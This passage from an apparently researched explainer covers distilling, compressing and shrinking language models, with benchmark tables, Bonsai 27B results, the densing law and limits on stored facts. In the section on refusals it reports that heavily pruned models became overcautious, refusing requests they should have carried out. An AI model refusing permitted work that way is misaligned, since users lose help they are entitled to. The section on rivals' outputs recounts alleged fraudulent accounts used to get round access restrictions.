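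Meta reports that Muse Glimmer scores close to other recent models of its size but is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, an earlier version of its teacher. So a student with a 28th of its teacher's parameters can be useful on a home computer, but it still falls well short of the teacher.

### How a student can pass its teacher

Even so, students in some of the Apple experiments ended up with a lower loss than their teachers. This does little to help shrink models if the student has to be larger or better trained than its teacher. A more useful way for a student to surpass its teacher is to learn from information that the teacher's ordinary answers don't contain.

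Self-distillation uses a teacher no larger than the student. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello and colleagues trained students with the same design as their teachers, and the students outperformed them. In newer versions, the teacher is a copy of the model that is given a correct solution to each problem and grades the attempts the model makes without the solution. The model gradually learns to do unaided what its copy could do with help. This requires correct solutions for the training problems, and *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* suggests that it works only if the model is capable enough to understand them.

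Another approach is to check the teacher's answers and keep only the correct ones. If a teacher solves a hard problem on 30 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, eight attempts give a 94 per cent chance of at least one correct solution. A student trained on the correct solutions learns from much better work than the teacher usually produces. *STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) used this method with a 6-billion-parameter model as its own teacher. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the examples that led to the right answer. When the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. The model's score on a common-sense test reached 72.5 per cent, compared with 60.0 for ordinary training on the answers and 73.0 for a model 30 times larger.

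Filtering needs a reliable way to check answers, such as a known solution, a program's tests or software that verifies proofs. Essays and advice usually have no such check. The teacher must also succeed at least occasionally. Even then, faulty reasoning can get through if it happens to end in the right answer.

RL after distillation has similar requirements, except that the student itself must sometimes succeed. Because the reward comes from the checker, the teacher's ability no longer limits the student. DeepSeek reported that RL improved its distilled models significantly. In 2025 the DeepScaleR project used RL to raise the AIME 2024 score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 from about 29 to 43 per cent, a large gain but still below R1's own 79.8 per cent.

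Microsoft's Phi-4 outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on some tests. GPT-4o had generated much of Phi-4's training data, though Microsoft also used carefully chosen human writing and checked some of the generated answers, for instance by running code. According to its technical report (2024), Phi-4 scored 56.1 per cent on GPQA and 80.4 per cent on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 50.6 and 74.6 for GPT-4o. It did far worse on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 3.0 per cent to GPT-4o's 39.4.

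### Disputes over training on rivals' outputs

Distillation can work with text alone, so a company can use a rival's model as a teacher without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. It alleged that they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

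Anthropic also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and noted that leading companies routinely distill their own models. It objected to the use of another company's model without permission. Fortune (2026), reporting the accusation, asked where industry standard practice begins.

DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, when OpenAI suspected it of using ChatGPT's outputs. In material published with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek's reply doesn't cover Anthropic's later allegations about Claude.

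Anthropic's figures indicate how much text the companies might have collected, but not how much it improved their models. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models, so it could be enough to teach specific skills. But it is far too little to replace pre-training, because at an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange it comes to 32 billion tokens, and developers now train even small models on trillions.

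### Whether small models need a larger one first

Small models can improve without learning from a larger one, at least in maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning alone took a 32-billion-parameter model to 47 per cent on AIME 2024, and STaR improved a small model by training it on its own reasoning that led to correct answers. The Apple experiments suggest that ordinary training can match distillation at predicting text if there is enough data and compute.

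But progress is slower and more expensive that way. Alibaba got better results with a teacher, using a tenth of the computing. For tasks without a reliable checker, the main alternative to a stronger teacher is human work, which is costly to collect. Most small models will therefore probably continue to follow larger ones. If companies stopped building larger models, small ones could still improve for some time by learning more from existing teachers, but their size would limit how much of the remaining gap they could close.

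It is becoming hard to test how far a small model could get without learning from a larger one. DeepSeek's account of its base model shows that ordinary web text now contains many answers from larger models, so even a developer who never deliberately uses a teacher may be distilling one.

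## Which abilities are lost first when a model is compressed

Compressed models lose rare facts before common ones, and they lose the ability to write out an exact answer before the ability to pick it from a list. A compressed model can fail badly at tasks with many steps while still scoring high on short questions. Quantizing a model to 4 bits causes much less of this damage than removing half its weights or distilling it to half its size.

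### Rare facts and exact answers

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) reports the most systematic test. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. The other four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. They then tested the models on 16 tasks with short answers, including sums, capital cities and science questions. The models answered in four formats: choosing from a list, writing only the answer, writing it in JSON (a strict format that programs can read), and writing it twice.

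The results fit a simple formula:

share of score kept = e^(−fragility × damage)

How much of its score above guessing a compressed model loses depends on the task and the answer format. Writing the answer was typically 1.4 times as fragile as choosing it, writing it in JSON 2.1 times, and writing it twice 6.5 times. A model that keeps 90 per cent of its score when choosing the answer would therefore keep about 86 per cent when writing it, 80 per cent when writing it in JSON and 50 per cent when writing it twice. Much of this is a loss of formatting rather than knowledge. At moderate damage, 83 per cent of the errors in writing an answer twice broke the required format, and most of those responses still contained the right answer.

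To test rare facts, Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital appear together in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The models lost the rarer pairs sooner, with a median correlation of 0.42 between a pair's frequency and how well it survived. The pattern was similar for science answers and held for every type of damage. When a damaged model gave the wrong capital, it was usually one that appears more often in the text.

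Some abilities are lost first partly because the model scores the right answer only slightly above the next best. If the right answer leads by 2 points and compression shifts the gap by 1, the model still chooses correctly, but with a lead of 0.5 it could switch to the wrong answer. In the experiments, a task with half the average lead was roughly four times as fragile. But rare answers were more fragile than common ones with similar leads. A model may store rare facts in fewer weights, so that each error does more harm. Wang and Bagci did not test this, which would require measuring where models store facts.

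Pruning may also remove rare facts because the sample text that guides it contains few of them. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because random damage, which uses no sample text, tended to remove the same facts.

### Maths, code and other long answers

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantization and distillation on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, removed half the weights, and the quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ, stored the weights in 4 bits. The distilled models, Minitron and Low-Rank Clone, have roughly half the original's parameters. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that each compressed model kept.

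| | Knowledge | Languages and bias | Reasoning | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| Wanda | 84 | 68 | 40 | 73 | 101 |
| SparseGPT | 86 | 74 | 48 | 88 | 101 |
| AWQ | 100 | 96 | 87 | 100 | 98 |
| GPTQ | 100 | 90 | 81 | 89 | 84 |
| Minitron, narrower | 95 | 65 | 61 | 45 | 84 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | | | | | |
| Wanda | 90 | 93 | 79 | 84 | 77 |
| SparseGPT | 93 | 94 | 76 | 69 | 78 |
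| AWQ | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 93 |
| GPTQ | 99 | 96 | 99 | 91 | 87 |
| Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 94 | 57 | 91 | 72 |

When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama, its reasoning suffered most. Pruning with Wanda lowered its score on GSM8K from 76.8 to 19.5 per cent. Quantization with GPTQ lowered that score only to 71.6 per cent, but it lowered Llama's score on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by a third, from 30.2 to 19.8 per cent. Qwen's score on MATH-500 fell only from 75.6 to 72.6 per cent. Very small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, were more vulnerable. They kept as little as 6 to 25 per cent of their GSM8K score when pruned and lost up to 30 per cent of it when quantized.

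Small errors can add up over a long solution. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes 50 steps without an error 61 per cent of the time. Lowering its reliability to 98 per cent per step cuts this to 36 per cent. On a question with a one-step answer, its accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

The damage can therefore appear suddenly. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) tested nine mixture-of-experts models that skipped some of the experts their routers had chosen. With six experts per token, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 97.5 per cent of its score on knowledge questions and slightly more on tasks with long answers. With two, it kept 60.4 per cent on knowledge but 13.5 per cent on maths and code. Maths and code suffered most in eight of the nine models when few experts remained. Compression may thus affect knowledge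 first, then do more harm to long solutions as it gets heavier.

### Less common languages and the choice of sample text

The language scores in the table are hard to interpret because half of each comes from BBQ, a test of social bias. A better comparison is between MMLU in English and Global-MMLU-Lite, which covers 14 languages. The distilled Llama kept 94 per cent of its MMLU score but only 76 per cent of its multilingual one. The GPTQ version kept 100 and 88 per cent. With Wanda the loss was larger in English, as the model kept 66 per cent of its MMLU score and 73 per cent of its multilingual one. Von Rad and colleagues also found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text.

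Some smaller models do lose more in such languages. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that quantizing Qwen3.5 4B lowered its score on common-sense questions by 8 per cent when they were written in Yoruba, but by only 1 per cent when they were written in Swahili. Across the models tested, scores fell more on translated questions than on those originally written in the language. The study suggests that quantization disrupts the way a model connects other languages to its mostly English reasoning. This explanation is inferred from test scores, so it still needs checking against the models' internal workings.

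The sample text used for pruning also affects which abilities survive. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) cites studies in which the language of the text affected which languages a pruned model preserved. Von Rad and colleagues found a similar effect for maths. When they replaced ordinary web text with maths and science problems, the pruned Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9 to 55 per cent, still well below the unpruned model's 76.8. Some of the sample problems came from GSM8K itself, so the gain on other maths tests might be smaller. The same change did not significantly help quantized models.

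### Tool use

To use a tool, a model has to choose the right function, fill in the details and write the request in the right format. Wang and Bagci found that 68 per cent of the errors caused by damage were formatting failures. In about three-quarters of those, the model had chosen the right function and details. Software that repairs badly formatted requests could fix many of these errors.

Other errors are harder to repair. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) pruned four models, retrained them to handle smart-home requests, and tested them on more than 19,500 requests. The models lost specific details before they lost the general meaning of a command. A model might still recognise a request to dim a light but choose the wrong light or brightness. Dense models tolerated a little pruning before getting sharply worse, while mixture-of-experts models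 tolerated considerably more pruning.

### Refusals and misplaced confidence

A compressed model can keep its abilities but become less safe, or the reverse. The safety scores in the table combine how well a model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wanda more than halved Llama's reasoning score without lowering its safety score, but it lowered Qwen's safety score by 23 per cent and its reasoning score by 21 per cent. Across 17 compressed models, von Rad and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much performance and how much safety a model kept (a correlation of −0.04).

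Even 4-bit quantization can affect safety. GPTQ lowered the safety score by 16 per cent in Llama and 13 per cent in Qwen, while AWQ lowered it by 2 and 7 per cent respectively. A combined score can also stay stable because opposite changes offset each other, such as more harmful answers and fewer refusals of harmless requests. Zhang and Lange found that heavily pruned dense models became too cautious, systematically refusing requests they should have carried out.

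Users may not notice that a model has become less accurate. Wang and Bagci report that damaged models still wrote fluent answers and that the models' confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. The researchers found no reliable way to estimate the loss of accuracy across models without testing them on questions with known answers.

### Bonsai 27B: a 27-billion-parameter model in 3.9 GB

In July 2026 PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, released a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes it as the first model of its class to run on a phone. The smaller of its two versions stores each weight as a plus or minus sign. Including scaling factors, it uses 1.125 bits per weight, or about 3.9 GB, compared with 54 GB at 16 bits per weight.

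A copy of PrismML's documentation, Hugging Face's *Bonsai 27B gguf*, lists results on 15 tests, with the models reasoning before they answered. These are some of them:

| | Original | 1-bit Bonsai | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 95.3 | 91.7 | 96% |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 95.1 | 89.6 | 94% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 87.8 | 76.4 | 87% |
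| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 93.4 | 82.8 | 89% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.0 | 52.4 | 77% |
| BFCL v3 (calling functions) | 77.1 | 70.7 | 92% |
| τ²-Bench (longer tasks with tools) | 82.9 | 61.3 | 74% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 79.9 | 60.5 | 76% |
| All 15 tests | 85.1 | 76.1 | 89% |

The 1-bit version's average on the two tool-use tests fell 14 points, from 80.0 to 66.0, although PrismML's announcement describes tool use as staying within a few points of the original. The loss in maths was small in points, but the share of problems the model gets wrong rose by about three-quarters, from 4.7 to 8.3 per cent.

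Bonsai lost more knowledge than an ordinary quantized version of the same model, but kept more of its ability in maths and code. PrismML compared it with a "2-bit" version that uses 2.8 bits per weight and takes up 9.4 GB. That version scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, 6 points above Bonsai. But it scored 57.5 on the 2026 AIME maths competition, compared with 87.1 for Bonsai, and 56.4 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 76.4. Heavy compression evidently doesn't have to destroy long reasoning first, though PrismML may have put particular effort into the skills it wanted to advertise.

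All these figures come from PrismML, and there appears to be no independent test of Bonsai's individual skills. Hugging Face's *Bonsai-27B for hipfire (.hfq)* compares another version's predictions with those of a 4-bit Qwen3.6 27B on about 4,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This measures how closely the two models agree about the next token, which is weak evidence of whether Bonsai can use tools or solve maths problems.

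Bonsai's ability to work with long documents is also uncertain. It accepts texts of up to 262,000 tokens, but none of the 15 tests is mainly about long documents, and neither von Rad and colleagues nor Wang and Bagci tested this ability. On phones, memory also limits the length of the text. PrismML says that an iPhone with 12 GB makes about 6 GB available to a model. Bonsai needs 5.6 GB with a 10,000-token text and 11.6 GB with 100,000 tokens. Quantizing the KV cache to 4 bits reduces the memory needed for 100,000 tokens to 6.8 GB, which is still too much.

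### Whether every method causes the same losses

On tasks with short answers, pruning and quantization tend to harm the same tasks in a given model. Wang and Bagci ranked tasks by how easily random damage affected them, and this ranking had a median correlation of 0.875 with the results of Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. This makes the losses fairly predictable. They used results from other model families and four tests of the compressed model to predict its accuracy on 12 other tasks, with a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Assuming the same loss on every task gave an error of 20 to 21 points.

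Under GPTQ, however, the order in one model barely correlated with the order in another, with a median correlation of 0.095. The order was also unreliable for reasoning, code, instruction following and tool use, where only 10 of 16 task-model combinations kept their place.

Judging by the few models tested, distillation doesn't remove abilities in a fixed order. The distilled Llama lost more of its ability to follow instructions than to reason, while the distilled Qwen did the opposite. This is understandable, because a student model learns from whatever text and teacher model its developer chooses. The GPTQ version of Llama was smaller than the distilled one (5.4 GB compared with 8.5 GB) and kept more of every ability except safety, where the two were about equal.

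### How averages and perplexity hide the damage

Models can gain points on multiple-choice tests by guessing, which would give a score of 25 per cent on MMLU. Llama scored 61.4 per cent on MMLU before compression and 27.6 per cent after pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern. It kept only 7 per cent of its points above the guessing level, although its raw score was still 45 per cent of the original.

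Guessing also affects comparisons between skills. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks suffer most. Nine of the differences shrank, disappeared or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared answers in the same format. Correcting for guessing narrows the gap between knowledge and reasoning in von Rad and colleagues' results but does not close it. With half its weights removed by Wanda, Llama kept 43 per cent of its MMLU points above guessing and 25 per cent of its GSM8K score. *The Benchmark Illusion* reports that pruned models could still select the right answer but could no longer write it.

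Perplexity hides losses because it averages over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token text depend on rare facts, and compression lowers the model's probability for each of them from 50 to 5 per cent. If nothing else changes, a perplexity of 6 rises only to about 6.14, even though the model has nearly lost all ten facts.

An average over many tests can hide a loss in the same way. In September 2026 PrismML released Bonsai 2 27B, a compressed version of Qwen3.8 27B that uses three possible values per weight. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports that it kept 98.2 per cent of the original's average score and calls it practically "lossless". That average did not include SWE-bench Verified, which requires fixing bugs in real software. On that test the compressed model scored 60.8, about a quarter below the original's 80.6, according to PrismML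 figures in IT之家's *约 1/9 体积保留 93.7% 编程能力*.

*Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* explains that PrismML then worked on long sequences of tool calls, including how the model responds when a step fails. The new version, released in November, scored 75.6 on SWE-bench Verified. On AppWorld, a test of tool use, its score rose from 51.2 to 90.5. Its LiveCodeBench score fell slightly, from 83.8 to 83.0, so that test alone would not have shown the improvement. Both versions take up 5.9 GB, so most of the earlier loss on SWE-bench Verified was avoidable even with so few bits.

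## Trend studies: how fast the parameters needed for a given score fall

Any further fall in the hardware footprint has to come mostly from new models that do more with fewer parameters. The best-known estimate of how fast this happens is the densing law, from *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024). By this estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves about every three months, a roughly 12-fold fall each year. Small models have clearly become much better for their size, but the estimated rate depends on a long extrapolation from tiny models, and part of the gain comes from training small models for longer.

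### From a score to an effective size

Benchmark scores don't translate simply into size. Ten more points might take twice as many parameters at one level and ten times as many at another. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a family of reference models as a measuring stick. They estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's score, and divide by the number that model actually has:

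capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The calculation has five steps:

1. **Train the reference models.** The team trained six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. The text came from the training data of MiniCPM-3-4B, a small model that the same team helped to make.
2. **Fit loss to size.** Loss here measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer to a benchmark question, including reasoning steps that GPT-4o wrote out. The formula is loss = a / parameters^α + b / tokens^β.
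3. **Fit score to loss.** Most of the reference models only guess on these benchmarks, so this step uses stronger models. The curve is S-shaped: scores stay near the guessing level when the loss is high and level off when it is very low.
4. **Run both formulas backwards.** The score gives a loss, and the loss gives an effective number of parameters. This step assumes that the reference model trained on one trillion tokens.
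5. **Divide** the effective number of parameters by the actual one.

As an example with made-up constants, suppose that a model trained on a trillion tokens of text has loss = 0.8 / √parameters + 0.1, with parameters in billions, and that score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(10 × (loss − 0.3))), where 25 per cent is the score from guessing.

| Reference model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.50 | 34% |
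| 16 billion | 0.30 | 63% |
| 64 billion | 0.20 | 80% |
| 256 billion | 0.15 | 86% |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 91% |

If a new model with 8 billion parameters scores 63 per cent, its loss should be about 0.30. A reference model would need 16 billion parameters to reach that loss, so the new model's density is 2.

### Twelve-fold or eleven-fold a year

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models, which are models that have finished pre-training but haven't yet had further training as assistants. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The law is a straight line through the record holders on a logarithmic scale:

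ln(highest density) = A × days since Llama 1 + B

A was about 0.0073, so density doubled every 95 days. The paper rounds A down to 0.007 for its headline figure, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 months.

A second edition appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. The yearly factor is 2^(12 ÷ months to double), which is 12.4 for the first edition's 3.3 months and 10.8 for the second's 3.5. The first edition's unrounded figure of 95 days would give about 14, so rounding changes its yearly factor by at least as much as the gap between the two editions.

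The first edition illustrates the law with MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released on 1 February 2024, which did about as well as Mistral 7B, released 127 days earlier on 27 September 2023. If density doubles every 95 days, it should have grown 2.5-fold in that time, so a model should have needed only about 2.8 billion parameters to match Mistral's performance. MiniCPM needed 2.4 billion, or 34 per cent of Mistral's 7 billion, which put it slightly ahead of the trend. This pair alone would imply that density grows 22-fold a year, so a single well-chosen example can greatly exaggerate the trend.

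Xiao and colleagues found that, on MMLU alone, density grew about 6-fold a year before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and about 14-fold a year afterward. They attribute the faster growth to more investment and a larger number of good open models.

Better chips add little to this rate. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 2.1 years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Combining that with the densing law shortens the doubling time only to 88 days.

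### Why compressed models usually have lower density

Xiao and colleagues also compared compressed models with the larger models they came from. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B come from Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B come from Gemma 2 27B. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its original. The paper concludes that pruning and distillation usually make models smaller but not denser.

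Distillation can still produce some of the strongest small models, because a model that is less dense than its original may be denser than other models of its own size. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model with a density of 2 performs like a 16-billion-parameter reference model. If a developer cuts it to 4 billion parameters and its density falls to 1.5, it performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model, which is still better than an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 1. Nvidia's Minitron models also lost some ability when they were cut down, but they were competitive with others of their size.

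The researchers suspect that models get too little training after they are compressed. This fits the Apple experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, in which a teacher model helped a student model reach a given level sooner, but the student still needed long training. Gemma 2 9B, one of the densest models in the first edition, was distilled, so distillation helped set the records on which the law is based.

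Density is based on the number of parameters, not their size in bytes, so it doesn't reflect quantization. The one-off saving from 4-bit weights comes on top of the reduction described by the densing law.

### A long way from the reference models

The largest reference model in the study has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens. A density of 3 for Gemma 2 9B implies that it matches a reference model with 27 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Nobody has trained that reference model, which would be 33 times as large as the largest one in the study and would need 20 times as much text.

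Small errors in the fitted curve greatly change the estimated growth rate over such a distance, because effective size depends on the loss raised to the power of 1/α. If the true α were a fifth higher than the fitted one, the estimate would fall from 12-fold a year to about 8-fold.

Xiao and colleagues tested part of the method. They fitted the curve from loss to score using only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it gave good predictions of the scores of two models with tens of billions. This is good evidence for the third step, but it doesn't test the second step, from size to loss, which involves the longest extrapolation.

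A different family of reference models could also give a different rate. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of research on training efficiency at MIT, explains that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and no progress against another. This happens when an innovation helps large models more than small ones. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their growth rate depends on the choice of reference models and benchmarks.

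### Record holders and old benchmarks

The law describes only the densest model at each date. That record can only rise, and it rises faster when more companies release models, even if the average model doesn't improve. But this probably explains only a little of the trend. If densities varied randomly by about a factor of two around a fixed average, going from 5 models to 30 would typically raise the record from 2.2 to about 4.1 times the average, whereas the recorded rise, from below 0.1 to about 3, is more than 30-fold. The more practical limitation is that a typical new model will be less dense than the law predicts.

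All the scores in the first edition come from five benchmarks: MMLU, a logic test called BBH, competition maths problems called MATH, and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. These had been public for years, so their questions may have leaked into training data. Near the top of the scale, a small leak has a large effect on a model's effective size, which quadruples in the example above when the score rises from 80 to 86 per cent.

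Xiao and colleagues tried to limit this problem by testing only base models, because the data used to train assistants may resemble the test questions. But they note that many developers now add such data during pre-training, and accept that some scores are probably inflated. They propose measuring density on newly written tests.

The old benchmarks have also become too easy. In the example, an unlimited reference model scores only 91 per cent, so a model that scores 93 cannot be assigned an effective size. Real curves have similar ceilings. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of progress, reports that OpenAI's o1 had reached 91.8 per cent on MMLU by December 2024. Extending the law to current models will therefore require harder tests, and the rate could be different on those tests.

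Five of the first edition's ten authors worked at ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models. The reference models used MiniCPM's training data, and the MiniCPM models include one of the densest models and the paper's main example. These ties don't show that the result is wrong, but they make independent confirmation more valuable.

The law has had little independent testing so far. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, call it "suspicious for many reasons". In a footnote, they object without elaborating to the tiny in-house reference models, to missing controls for other explanations, and to "statistical tricks" that they say make the result look more significant. Nobody outside the original team appears to have refitted the law with models from 2026. The nearest thing to a test is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), in which Bojie Li found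 no improvement per parameter in recalling obscure facts but agreed that density has risen on reasoning benchmarks.

### Smaller models, longer training

Benjamin and Lawrence also ask whether density grows only because developers put more computing into each small model. Xiao and colleagues partly agree, attributing most of the growth to more and better training data. They note that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

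Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a budget of 10^24 operations can train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens, or one with 8 billion parameters on 21 trillion. If the two models got the same score, the smaller one would be almost nine times as dense, even though it used no new technique and took just as much computation to train.

Training on more text can raise density only so far. In the example above, suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model just like the reference models but on ten times as much text, and this halves the part of the loss that depends on data. The model's density would be about 1.5. Even with unlimited text, its density would be at most 2.4, because the rest of its loss depends on its size. Further growth would have to come from better data, better designs or better teacher models.

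Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide evidence on how much of the improvement in scores came from training compute alone. They used thousands of open models to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of training compute, then checked whether later models beat it. On four of six tests, including BBH and a harder version of MMLU, the estimate still held for later models. On difficult maths problems, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

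Small models may therefore have improved on knowledge and logic largely because they trained for longer, while in maths developers also found ways to get better results from the same amount of computing. The time comparisons run only to March 2025, and each later period lasts three months, so a slow improvement on the other tests could have gone unnoticed.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance among the leading models. It explained less among weaker models, which include most small models, so better methods probably matter more for small models.

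Whether a small model is good because of clever methods or an expensive training run makes no difference to someone running it at home, but it affects how long the trend can last. Developers can't keep increasing the amount of training text tenfold, and each increase helps a small model less than the one before.

### Training compute and price

Researchers have also measured how fast training becomes more efficient. By one widely cited estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, which avoids relying on a few old tests. It found faster progress than earlier studies did, though its results are broadly consistent with theirs.

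An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimated that the training compute needed to match an earlier model fell much faster than older estimates suggest, by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. But the results for individual levels of capability ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither figure is reliable. Unlike the older estimates, this one includes gains from distillation and from training after pre-training, which partly explains why it is higher.

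Progress at the largest scale may not carry over to small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a 10-fold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold. According to the MIT summary, 91 per cent of the total gain at the 2025 frontier came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer design that current language models use, and a better balance between model size and training text.

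The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025 among the models that offered the best performance for the money. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, so a reasoning model with cheap tokens still counted as expensive if it used enough of them.

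The rate varied widely around this average. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers had 21 prices, too few to establish any progress. They then looked only at open models, where competition leaves less room for high profit margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining fall was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

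Comparisons of single models can suggest faster falls. Xiao and colleagues note that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.075 per million tokens between December 2022 and August 2024, or about 28-fold a year. According to Kaliaperumal, in 2026 OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna beat the company's eleven-week-old flagship, GPT-5.5, on 7 of 10 tests of professional and agentic work at a fifth of the token price. But Luna lost on 14 of the 23 tests overall, and it scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on one test of recall from long texts.

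The table brings these rates together. Each of them can change a great deal while the others stay the same.

| What falls, for a given level of performance | Fall per year | Why it can't stand in for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (densing law) | 11- to 12-fold | Longer training can reduce the parameters needed without reducing training compute. The rate also leaves out savings from quantization. |
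| Training compute, 2012–2023 | About 2.5-fold | The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, so cheaper training need not mean less memory. |
| Training compute, 2023–2025 (informal estimate) | 16- to 60-fold | It has the same limitation, and the results vary enormously between levels of capability. |
| Price of running a benchmark (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5- to 10-fold | Competition and cheaper chips lower the price without changing the model. |
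| Price with hardware and competition removed | About 3-fold | A mixture-of-experts model can be cheap to run and still need a great deal of memory. |

Multiplying these rates together would count some improvements several times, since better training data can reduce all of the quantities at once. Using the wrong rate can also make a forecast badly wrong. Llama 3.1 405B has 15 times as many parameters as the 27 billion that fit on a 24 GB card at 4 bits. If the parameters needed for a given score fall 12-fold a year, a model small enough for the card should match it after about 13 months. Using the 3-fold rate for prices instead would give about two and a half years.

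## How many facts a parameter can hold: a limit on shrinking

The number of parameters needed for a given score can't keep falling 12-fold a year for everything a model does. One short procedure for addition covers endless sums, but each unrelated fact takes up its own space, so a model needs a minimum size to store a given number of facts. The best-known experiments put the capacity of a language model at about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. Tests of released models suggest that new ones recall obscure facts little better than older ones of the same size. A small model can get around part of this limit by looking facts up.

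### The counting argument

A university's founding year takes about 9 bits to record if there are 500 possible years, because the answers to nine yes-or-no questions can distinguish 512 possibilities. The founding years of a million universities take about 9 million bits if the years are unrelated.

No training method can avoid this. A model whose weights take up b bits can be in at most 2^b different states. If there are N facts, each with D equally likely values, the facts can combine in D^N ways, and a model that gets them all right has to be in a different state for each combination. Therefore:

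bits in the weights ≥ number of facts × log₂(possible values per fact)

The limit applies only to facts that a model can't work out from others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested it with computer-generated biographies of invented people, which makes the information in each one easy to count:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
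| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The city of work adds no information, because everyone works where their employer is headquartered. Real facts have many such connections, so a real biography contains less information than its length suggests.

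### Measuring the capacity of a parameter

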